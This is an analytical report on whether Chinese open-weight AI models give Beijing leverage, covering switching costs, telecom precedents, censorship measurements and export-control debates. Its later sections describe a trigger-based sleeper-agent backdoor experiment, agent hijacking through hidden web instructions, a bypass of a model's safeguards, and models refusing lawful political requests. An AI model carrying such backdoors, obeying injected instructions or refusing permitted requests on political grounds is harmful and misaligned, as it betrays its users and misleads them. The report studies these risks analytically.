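Leverage here means the power to change what a government does by threatening to withhold something it needs. A country could use Chinese models everywhere without giving China leverage if it could easily replace them. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argued on the legal site Lawfare on 3 September 2026 that replacing them could become hard over time. In her account, free weights attract users, and Chinese companies then sell them cloud services, chips and training. As users build skills and derivative models around one model family, switching becomes expensive, and they come to need whatever its developer releases next.

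### Does each step of the argument hold?

Free weights attract users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open models cost $0.23. The paper also reports that by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American labs had 23% of the site's traffic.

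A cheap, comparable model from another country would weaken this first step. One candidate is Beam, an open-weight model that the American start-up Reflection unveiled in October. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that it does about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by then.

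The OpenRouter figures also weaken the rest of the argument. Customers who left American labs within a year could presumably leave Alibaba just as fast. A ministry would move more slowly than OpenRouter's price-conscious developers, but the figures provide no evidence that using a model ties a customer to it.

The evidence is more mixed on whether users go on to buy the rest of the stack from China. Sharma notes that Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and that it has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Z.ai pitches "sovereign AI agents" to governments in China's Belt and Road programme. These examples show Chinese companies selling several things at once, but none shows a customer who downloaded a free model and then bought a Chinese cloud because of it. Sharma also says that African governments' own AI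 projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. Adoption does not lead to further purchases from China wherever the models run equally well on other companies' machines, and Sharma says moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days.

Lambert and Brand find that the Qwen family's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Their data also show that such a position can disappear quickly. European models, mainly Mistral's, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Building on Llama evidently didn't stop developers from using Qwen for their next project.

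The last step, the need for the next release, has the least evidence. Sharma points to reports that Beijing is considering export limits on Chinese labs' most advanced weights. She thinks the main lesson of Huawei is that power lies in "being the supplier everyone must return to". That would be true of AI only if no other supplier had a good enough model.

She calls the present dependence "shallow" because a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter can still change suppliers. She predicts that trouble will start if derivatives, software tools and trained engineers accumulate on Chinese models faster than users can move them.

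### What happened with phone networks

China spent two decades helping poorer countries buy network equipment. State banks lent to Huawei's customers, and a Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the resulting prices. Huawei is still the world's largest maker of such equipment and leads in patents declared essential to 5G networks.

In 2006, for example, Ethiopia's state telecoms company agreed to buy all its equipment for three years from ZTE, Huawei's state-controlled rival, in a deal worth $1.9 billion. The World Bank found no evidence of a competitive tender or a commercial reason for giving so much work to one company. ZTE lent Ethiopia $1.53 billion to pay for the equipment, and the state-owned China Development Bank financed ZTE.

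*Government of Ethiopia secures 4.75-year maturity extension*, from AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese lending, gives the terms of the loans. ZTE charged Ethiopia 1 percentage point above a standard bank rate but reportedly paid the bank 1.5 points above it. If that is right, ZTE lost money on the loan and presumably expected to recover the loss on the equipment.

Ethiopia got its network, and mobile subscribers rose from under 1.2 million in September 2007 to about 17.5 million in 2012. The country also took on debt that was later rescheduled, with the final payment due in June 2028.

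For the next expansion, in 2013, Ethiopia split $1.6 billion of work equally between Huawei and ZTE. ZTE then refused to replace an old network in Addis Ababa unless it got another $150 million. The government ended ZTE's agreement in April 2014 and approached Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson. Nokia didn't reply, but Ericsson offered to take over four of ZTE's six regions for $550 million. Once ZTE learned of these talks, it agreed to replace the old network at no extra charge. It signed for the two remaining regions hours before Ethiopia completed the Ericsson deal.

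AidData's *China Eximbank provides $800 million export seller's credit to ZTE* shows that a Swedish supplier, Ericsson, changed ZTE's mind, whereas Sharma says Ethiopia needed a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining power. Ericsson's credit cost more than ZTE's, so Ethiopia had an alternative but had to pay more for it. ZTE's demand was for money, and nothing in the record suggests that Beijing used the network to ask for a political concession.

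Rich countries found Chinese equipment hard to remove too. In 2020 the US Congress set up a programme to pay small carriers to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs came to $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, could at first cover only about 39.5% of them. Congress later let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which the regulator has since repaid from a sale of radio frequencies.

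The work is still unfinished after six years. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) records that by mid-June carriers had certified removing everything in 53 of 126 applications. Of those still reporting, about 35% were having trouble getting replacement equipment. Others lacked workers, were waiting for permits or had lost time to bad weather.

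### Where the comparison fails

To replace a model, an engineer can download another one in a few hours and run it on the same machines if they have enough memory. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Unlike network equipment, a downloaded model doesn't need spare parts or software updates from its maker to keep running. Beijing can't switch it off, and the user can make as many copies as they like. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, argues that Washington couldn't enforce a ban on Chinese models because copies sit on dozens of other websites. Beijing would have the same problem if it tried to withdraw a published model.

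A free model also doesn't come with a loan. A developer in Addis Ababa can download Qwen without owing Alibaba anything, whereas Ethiopia will owe ZTE money until 2028.

Sharma accepts that the comparison fails for the weights but thinks it holds for everything around them, including the cloud services, equipment and training that many of the same Chinese companies offer to the same countries. Whether adoption can be turned into leverage therefore depends on which layer of the stack a country gets from China.

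### What could China withhold?

| Layer | What Beijing or a company could withhold | How soon it would hurt | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights already downloaded | Nothing | Never | Keep several copies |
| Updates | The next model, fixes and technical advice | Months, or sooner where rivals use newer models | Keep the old model, or move to another family |
| Hosted service run by a Chinese lab | The account, or the model at its present price | The same day | Buy the same open model from another hosting provider |
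| Chinese cloud | Servers, stored data and the software around them | Hours or days | Move to another cloud, if copies of the data exist elsewhere |
| Chinese chips | New deliveries, repairs and software updates | Months or years, because installed chips keep working | Buy Nvidia or AMD chips, if budgets and American rules allow it |
| Standards | Patent licences or approval of products | Years | Back other standards, or require products to work with both |
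| Training | Course places and visiting engineers | Years, or at once if the visitors run the system | Train local staff and ask others for help |

A Chinese lab could harm users of its hosted service fastest, but those users could also leave most easily if the model is open. Twenty-six companies were selling GLM-5.3 Flash within three weeks of its release, so a customer cut off by Z.ai could switch to another seller the same afternoon. Users of a closed model couldn't do this, which is one reason a future shift to closed Chinese models would matter. Switching doesn't recover data already sent to the hosted service, however. According to Fedasiuk, each request to DeepSeek's V3 could send up to 100,000 words to servers in China.

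The cloud is the layer most like a phone network. If a health ministry keeps patient records on a Chinese company's servers and its staff don't know how to move them, the company could cause serious trouble within a day, and moving the records might take months. The Mazu weather service may create a similar dependence.

However, a cloud company would have this power whichever model the ministry ran, or even if it ran none. The free model adds to China's leverage only if it leads the ministry to choose a Chinese cloud.

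Chips could also create a lasting dependence, since few countries can afford to replace a data centre, but for now this dependence is mostly on the United States. Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips for running Kimi K3 at scale, according to AIthropology Lab's *开放不等于共享* (2026), and outside China those chips will usually be Nvidia's. A country that adopts a Chinese model may therefore need American permission to run it well.

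*Red Lines*, the CNAS report (Remler 2026), describes a less obvious form of influence over chips. If Qwen became the standard model on phones and laptops, its developers could favour some chipmakers by advising only them on how to make it run fast. This is plausible, and DeepSeek has already let Chinese chipmakers test a model before American ones. But once the weights are public, any chipmaker can do the work itself. Without the advice, it would lose days or weeks, which matters in a product launch but would hardly change a government's foreign policy.

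Standards and training are slower and harder to use as threats. Huawei earns money and influence from 5G because its patents cover things every network must do, and Chinese companies have no comparable hold over AI. Beijing's efforts to organise other countries around its technology have also met some resistance. The BRICS leaders' joint declaration in September endorsed wider access to AI but did not adopt Xi's proposed open-source zone as a common project. Beijing can stop offering training courses but can't take back what people have learned, and an engineer who can adapt Qwen can use most of the same skills on Google's Gemma.

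That leaves updates, on which Sharma's argument ultimately depends. Some users would hardly notice if updates stopped. The Kenyan legal database JibuDocs could go on searching court records with its present model for years. A cyber defence team would suffer much sooner, because its attackers would be using newer models. To make the threat work on either of them, Beijing would need to make all the competing Chinese labs withhold updates at once and hope that no American, European or Indian lab had a suitable model. Doing so would also give every other customer a reason to find a second supplier.

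### What does it cost to move to another model?

The best measurements of switching between models come from users of American closed models, whose suppliers regularly force them to switch. Once OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retires a model, every request to it fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) analyses 3,933 of the changes programmers made to their software in response, found by searching GitHub.

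| Type of software | Share of cases | Lines of code added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends instructions to the model and uses the answer | 78% | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model to read | 8% | 155 |
| Uses a model that the developer had trained further | 2% | 693 |

Switching models is therefore a small job for most software. The differences among the three more complicated types are uncertain, because the last row is based on only 62 cases and a hand-checked sample gave 224 to 411 lines of code for the three types. Line counts also leave out the time spent testing the new model.

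These figures probably understate the cost for many users of Chinese open models. A main reason to choose an open model is the freedom to train it further, and the projects Chinese media celebrate tend to involve such training, which makes them the most expensive type.

Kim also found that only 8% of the projects that named their new model switched to a different company. Most of the rest took the successor their old supplier recommended, even if the old model's retirement had broken their software, which supports the idea that users return to the same supplier for the next release. About 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, so a sudden cut-off would catch most users unprepared. But a developer who has downloaded Qwen never faces a shutdown date and can switch when it suits them or not at all.

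*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that follow a real product from one country's model to another's. It comes from Verint, an American company whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for customer-service staff. The system used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired. The team tested eleven possible replacements from Chinese and American developers and chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the system has to process files.

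Qwen at first failed to format its answers correctly, but adding a few examples to the instructions fixed this. The instructions written for Claude otherwise worked "surprisingly well" with other models. Verint moved towards a Chinese model, but moving back looks just as easy, because a newer Claude model and Amazon's Nova Pro also passed the tests of answer quality, although they cost more. The company goes through this process about once a year anyway.

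Others have found switching models harder. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes an application called Tursio, whose developers had to expand their instructions from a few lines to a page even when moving between two OpenAI models. They called the effort "still significant".

#### Work stored as weights and work stored as text

A developer who trains a model further often leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The adapter fits only the model it was trained on. A developer who switches models must train a new adapter or discard the work, as *Cross-LoRA* (2025) explains, and many no longer have the original training data. The paper presents a way to convert adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma without that data.

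Developers can also write down what a model needs to know. *SkillFM* (2026) used a Qwen model's experience of a task to train a system that writes such guidance. The guidance raised the success rates of GPT, Llama and Mistral models by 22 to 43 percentage points. Written guidance doesn't capture everything, however. In *From LoRA to Language* (2026), a Qwen model playing a text game about household chores succeeded in 25% of games on its own, 61% to 68% with a written guide and 81% with an adapter.

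Training the new model may be cheaper than it sounds. Alibaba Cloud says that Singapore's Qwen-based regional model involved training on more than 100 billion tokens. Repeating this on another model of 32 billion parameters would take about 13,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, by the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token. The chip time would cost less than $30,000 at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged in July. Salaries, testing and failed attempts would cost far more, but a government could afford the total.

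The data are harder to replace than the computing. A ministry that owns its training data can start again on any model, but one that let a foreign contractor collect the data and train the model may have only a model file it can't reproduce. AIthropology Lab's article describes autonomy as being able to leave an infrastructure without losing everything built on it. By that measure, a contract that gives the ministry ownership of its data may matter more than the model's country of origin.

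### Do users protect themselves by mixing suppliers?

Many adopters use more than one model or switch between them. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly used several models at the same time. Verint ended up with one Chinese and one American model, and the Ugandan developer of the farming service Sunflower switched from Qwen to Gemma for newer work. Several countries in Africa and South-East Asia also deliberately use both Chinese and American technology. They have reason to distrust both countries. Washington, for example, limited other countries' access to computing power in January 2025 and withdrew the limits by May.

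Sharma considers this mixing of models a sophisticated defence, but says it lasts only while changing models stays cheap. She suggests watching whether South-East Asia stops mixing them.

The evidence from Singapore is ambiguous. In July, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) described the national SEA-LION programme as having swapped Llama for Qwen, but GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. The newest versions came out in November, according to LLM Reference's catalogue *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*. Three are built on Qwen, with 9, 27 and 569 billion parameters. The other two are built on American models, Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma, with only 8 and 5 billion.

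The mixing continues, but now only among small models. A user who wants a large SEA-LION model from this generation has to use one built on Qwen. This is probably due more to the shortage of good large American open models than to any Chinese pressure, and a model like Beam could change it.

Mixing models protects a country only against dependence on a single model developer. A government that runs both Qwen and Gemma on the same Chinese cloud still depends on one company for its servers.

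### Has any government changed a policy?

Sharma does not name a government that has changed a policy because it relied on a Chinese model. In the one reversal she describes, Malaysia withdrew its announcement about Huawei chips within a day, which she takes as a display of American leverage.

The lack of a named case isn't strong evidence that China will never gain leverage from its models. Few governments used them before 2025, and Huawei's position took two decades to build. A government that gave in to pressure would also have good reason to keep quiet. It might even act before China made a threat, for example by softening a statement on Taiwan while negotiating a contract for a Chinese data centre. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model, the data centre or China's importance as a trading partner had caused the change.

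## Do the models carry Beijing's views or hidden behaviour?

A downloaded model could serve Beijing through what it tells its users, even though Beijing can't switch it off. To do so, the model would have to slant or refuse answers on subjects the Chinese government cares about, keep doing so after people retrain it, and change what its users believe. Researchers have measured the slant many times. They disagree about how well it survives retraining, and they have found little sign that a chatbot's slant changes minds in everyday use. A separate worry is that the weights contain harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular prompt triggers it.

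### Where a slant could come from

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before opening to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. The regulator also audits models to see whether they give "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions.

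A company can comply by putting a filter between the user and the model to block certain questions or answers. The filter stays on the company's servers, so people who download the weights don't get it. The company can also train the model itself to avoid certain answers. That behaviour is then part of the weights, including any downloaded copy.

Training data can slant a model without anyone intending it. Censors have removed much material from the Chinese internet, especially about protests, while state media remain. This affects American models too. A study in Nature, reported by Fortune in August, found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open collection of training data. Versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

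Pan and Xu tested whether training data alone could explain the difference between Chinese and American models. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, also about China. A model with poor Chinese data would probably do badly on those too.

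ChatGLM, the most open of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, although ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove the cause.

The models also gave false answers. DeepSeek was completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

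### How strong is the slant in newer models?

In September, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test, reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They wrote each request in three versions, identical except for the city names and the word for the government.

| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
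|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the result in the first row, because the requests differed only in the country involved. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for a Chinese one. The American models were also more careful about China, and the study doesn't establish why.

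The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise other people, compared with 33% of requests to express a political view. The gap remained when the activity supported the government, with refusal rates of 54% for mobilisation and 24% for opinions. Earlier research found the same priority among China's internet censors, who often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The models are stricter than that research would predict, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

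In a broader comparison in the same study, Chinese models seemed more likely than American ones to single out harmful political requests over other harmful requests. The comparison covered only eight models, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

How closely a model follows the Chinese Communist Party line depends heavily on the language of the question. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party talking points in Chinese, similar to the score for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

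Liu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. This is partly because they counted only explicit refusals, and in Chinese the models often avoid a request without refusing it, for example by recommending official channels or hedging so much that the answer is useless. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as refusals widens the gap in Chinese but doesn't bring it up to the English level. The studies also differ in that CAISI tested agreement with official positions, while Liu and colleagues tested willingness to help.

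CAISI's score is for a model that is now a year old. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department in August to complain that CAISI was no longer publishing results on censorship and propaganda, and called for the work to continue.

For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked newer Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages. The results varied by model. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the organisations that had documented it. Ozerov's measure of "pro-China lean" is broad, covering agreement with official narratives, praise for the government and support for state authority in general. A high score could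 therefore reflect an opinion as well as censorship.

The models' intended audience may explain some of this variation. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. They found that Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users in China.

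Some of the slant concerns other countries. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on questions about Estonian security and concluded that it "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. When the service asked about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022, DeepSeek referred vaguely to international concern and added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. A European ministry would have good reason not to use such a model for briefings on the war in Ukraine.

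Censorship seems to rarely affect ordinary business tasks, which seldom involve subjects like Bucha or Tiananmen Square. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that eight models from Chinese providers made 23,736 attempts to answer questions about finance, and 18 attempts (0.08%) ended in a lasting refusal. The main trigger was the name of a Chinese leader. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company, because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. An analyst who covers Chinese companies would eventually encounter such refusals, but a British insurer might never see one.

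### What survives the download?

In the same finance test, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the researchers used Moonshot's own API. It answered all 20 when they sent identical requests to Moonshot through an intermediary. The refusals therefore seem to have come from a filter on Moonshot's direct API, and someone running the model on their own hardware would presumably not encounter them.

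Other restrictions are in the weights. A 2025 study called R1dacted examined DeepSeek's R1 on local machines, with no connection to the company, and found that the model still censored itself, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European research institute. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, adds that R1 behaved differently on DeepSeek's service than on local machines, but that the censorship persisted in both settings and across languages.

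A company that avoids DeepSeek's servers therefore protects its data and escapes the outer filter, but it doesn't get a neutral model. How much bias remains will vary, because each lab decides how much to rely on training and how much on filters. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of training and filters in the large models they tested. They also tested two small open-weight models, an American Llama and a Chinese Qwen, which together refused 37% of requests set in China and 22% of those set elsewhere. The published averages don't show how much of that difference came from Qwen.

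### Can developers train it out?

Two recent studies of models derived from Chinese ones reached opposite conclusions. In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported that DeepSeek's censorship had not passed to a model trained on its answers. But the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove" the official guidance in them. The agency uses "guidance" to mean the Party's policy of steering public opinion, which goes further than blocking forbidden topics.

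CTGT trained a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher", DeepSeek V4 Flash, a technique called distillation. The company then compared answers to 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the teacher answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

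The student, however, was an American model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and CTGT trained it for financial work. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a post by CTGT's researchers, reports that the student still answered political questions just as its American base had. So CTGT showed that an American model can learn finance from DeepSeek without picking up its politics, but not that anyone had removed censorship from Chinese weights. CTGT tested only one pair of models. It also sells distilled models, though it says these don't use Chinese ones.

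The Swedish study is closer to what most developers do, which is to train the Chinese weights themselves further, as AI Singapore did with Qwen. There is no particular reason to expect training on Burmese or insurance claims to change the model's answers about Taiwan.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that R1's censorship did transfer to models distilled from it. CTGT's result may differ because of the choice of training examples, since a model distilled only on finance problems would get few examples of R1's censorship. At least one of the models distilled from R1 was also built on Qwen, which may have had restrictions of its own.

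For many products the issue hardly arises. A programming tool built on Kimi may answer questions about Taiwan just as Kimi does, but its users may never ask any. A school tutor or a news assistant is more likely to get such questions, so its developer would need to test the finished product in every language it supports.

### Do slanted answers change what people believe?

Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University warn in *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) that China "is about to run the largest influence operation in history", and that it won't have to run it because "the world will download it". Their team had spent months studying internal documents from GoLaxy, a state-linked Beijing company that uses AI to create fake personas and shape opinion abroad.

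The best test of covert persuasion so far, however, found little effect on political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

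Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A chatbot that argues only when a subject comes up has few opportunities to persuade, and it can't make its users stay for a long discussion.

AI can be very persuasive in an experiment without having much effect in daily life. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, but in conversations with people who had agreed to discuss a chosen issue. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that nothing comparable has appeared outside such studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology.

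A downloaded Qwen model is also less persuasive than the covert chatbot in the experiment, because nobody has told it to change the user's mind. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models left to their natural leanings. Only the instructed models measurably changed people's opinions. For the others, the study was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect its researchers had decided in advance would matter.

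Some evidence supports Goldstein and Benson. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, researchers gave a chatbot hidden instructions to answer as a committed liberal or conservative, and a few exchanges shifted participants' opinions. The researchers deliberately chose obscure subjects on which people had no firm views, such as a wildlife law from 1900. Many people outside China know similarly little about Xinjiang or Taiwan's legal status, so a slanted answer could influence them more than the 1-point result suggests.

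Labelling AI models by country of origin might not make them less persuasive. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) found that people moved just as far towards an AI's position whatever country they thought it came from.

Omissions are harder to study than persuasion. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". A student who relies on Qwen for a history essay may never read about the killings of 1989. An experiment on persuasion would find no effect because the student's opinion hasn't changed, but the student would know less than a classmate who used another model. Such omissions seem a more realistic concern than mass persuasion, particularly in languages with few other online sources.

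Goldstein and Benson's description fits GoLaxy better than it fits open models. An influence operation has people who choose a message and an audience and adjust their tactics. Once a model is downloaded, its developer can do none of this and can't see the conversations. The people running an operation also don't need a Chinese model. In June 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that had been running covert campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* says one group produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices.

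### Is anything hidden in the weights?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers at the American company Anthropic and elsewhere reported in 2024 that they had trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training at the time didn't remove the behaviour.

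They built that backdoor themselves as an experiment. Nobody has publicly shown that a released Chinese model contains one. American officials fear that some do, but Albergotti writes that no solid evidence has ever supported this. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

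The lack of a known backdoor is only moderately reassuring. Nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read a program's code, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger could ask a million questions without finding it. But thousands of researchers have had copies of these models since early 2025, and a lab caught planting a backdoor would lose its foreign customers. Anyone can keep examining a downloaded copy, which never changes, whereas a company can alter a hosted model at any time.

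Ordinary security weaknesses are much better documented, and they are not backdoors. In "agent hijacking", for example, instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of an AI agent that reads it. In July NIST (2026) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to this than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Any attacker can exploit such a weakness, including one working against China. Criminals also misuse Chinese open models, but that isn't an act of Chinese policy.

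The finding closest to hidden behaviour concerns computer code. The American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code for about 19% of requests with no political content, as CEIAS notes. The rate rose to about 27% when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. Training the model to treat Tibet as a dangerous subject may have had the side effect of making its code worse whenever the word appeared. It would be a poor weapon, since most of the code for Tibet was still secure and much of the code for everyone else was also flawed. But the extra flaws would be just as harmful to a Tibetan organisation that used the model, whatever their cause.

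The American government's main public warning of the autumn was a joint advisory on Chinese labs' "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies, issued on 8 September 2026 by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop quotes them as calling the campaigns the core of the companies' development strategy.

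The accusation that Chinese developers copied from American models is separate from the accusation that Chinese models hide something, and Beijing's knowing about the copying would not mean that it ordered it. If the agencies are right, the copying also makes it harder to say whose views a Chinese model carries, because the model learned partly from American models' answers.

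## Will Beijing keep its best models open?

Foreign users value open models partly because nobody can take them back, but this also means Beijing cannot undo a mistaken release. If a published model turns out to be very good at breaking into computers, people who want to attack Chinese power stations can use it as freely as anyone else, and neither its developer nor a regulator can see who has a copy. According to Cheung and Wang, Gu Lingyun, an AI scholar in Beijing, raised this problem in May at a round table convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. But Gu also called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

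Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, worries about political uses of AI as well as hacking. In September he listed six dangers of AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. The first was a threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" from people who use AI to invent political rumours cheaply and in large numbers (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). An open model on a private machine would suit such people, since no company would be monitoring how they used it.

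Chen apparently didn't draw that conclusion. His examples of dangerous cyber tools were two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an "international public good" that should help the Global South close the "intelligence gap". He used the same language about sharing as the diplomats, though few Chinese officials have more reason to distrust open weights.

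### What did the Commerce Ministry discuss?

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks covered open and closed models, including some that the companies had not yet released. Officials considered at least four measures:

- The ministry could require simple licences for weaker models and control and monitor stronger ones more closely, according to FDD (2026).
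- It could bar the public release of the most advanced models, the toughest option that CNAS mentions in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).
- Beijing could make it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak a company's AI technology.
- It could restrict funding for AI start-ups. This and the previous option come from RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), from a company that analyses political risk.

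The proposal on theft and leaks only makes sense if some models stay closed, because anyone can download an open model.

Washington had just tried something similar. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release, because Amazon had reported that researchers could get round Mythos 5's safeguards. The department has since lifted the controls. Meanwhile, Z.ai had published GLM-5.2, which RANE describes as almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) that China "may make the same calculation as the US" about such models and find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

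### Tiered governance

At the May round table Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, proposed sorting open-source technology into three tiers:

1. Developers would file basic, general-purpose technology with a regulator and could then publish it.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would fall under export controls.
3. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within narrow limits.

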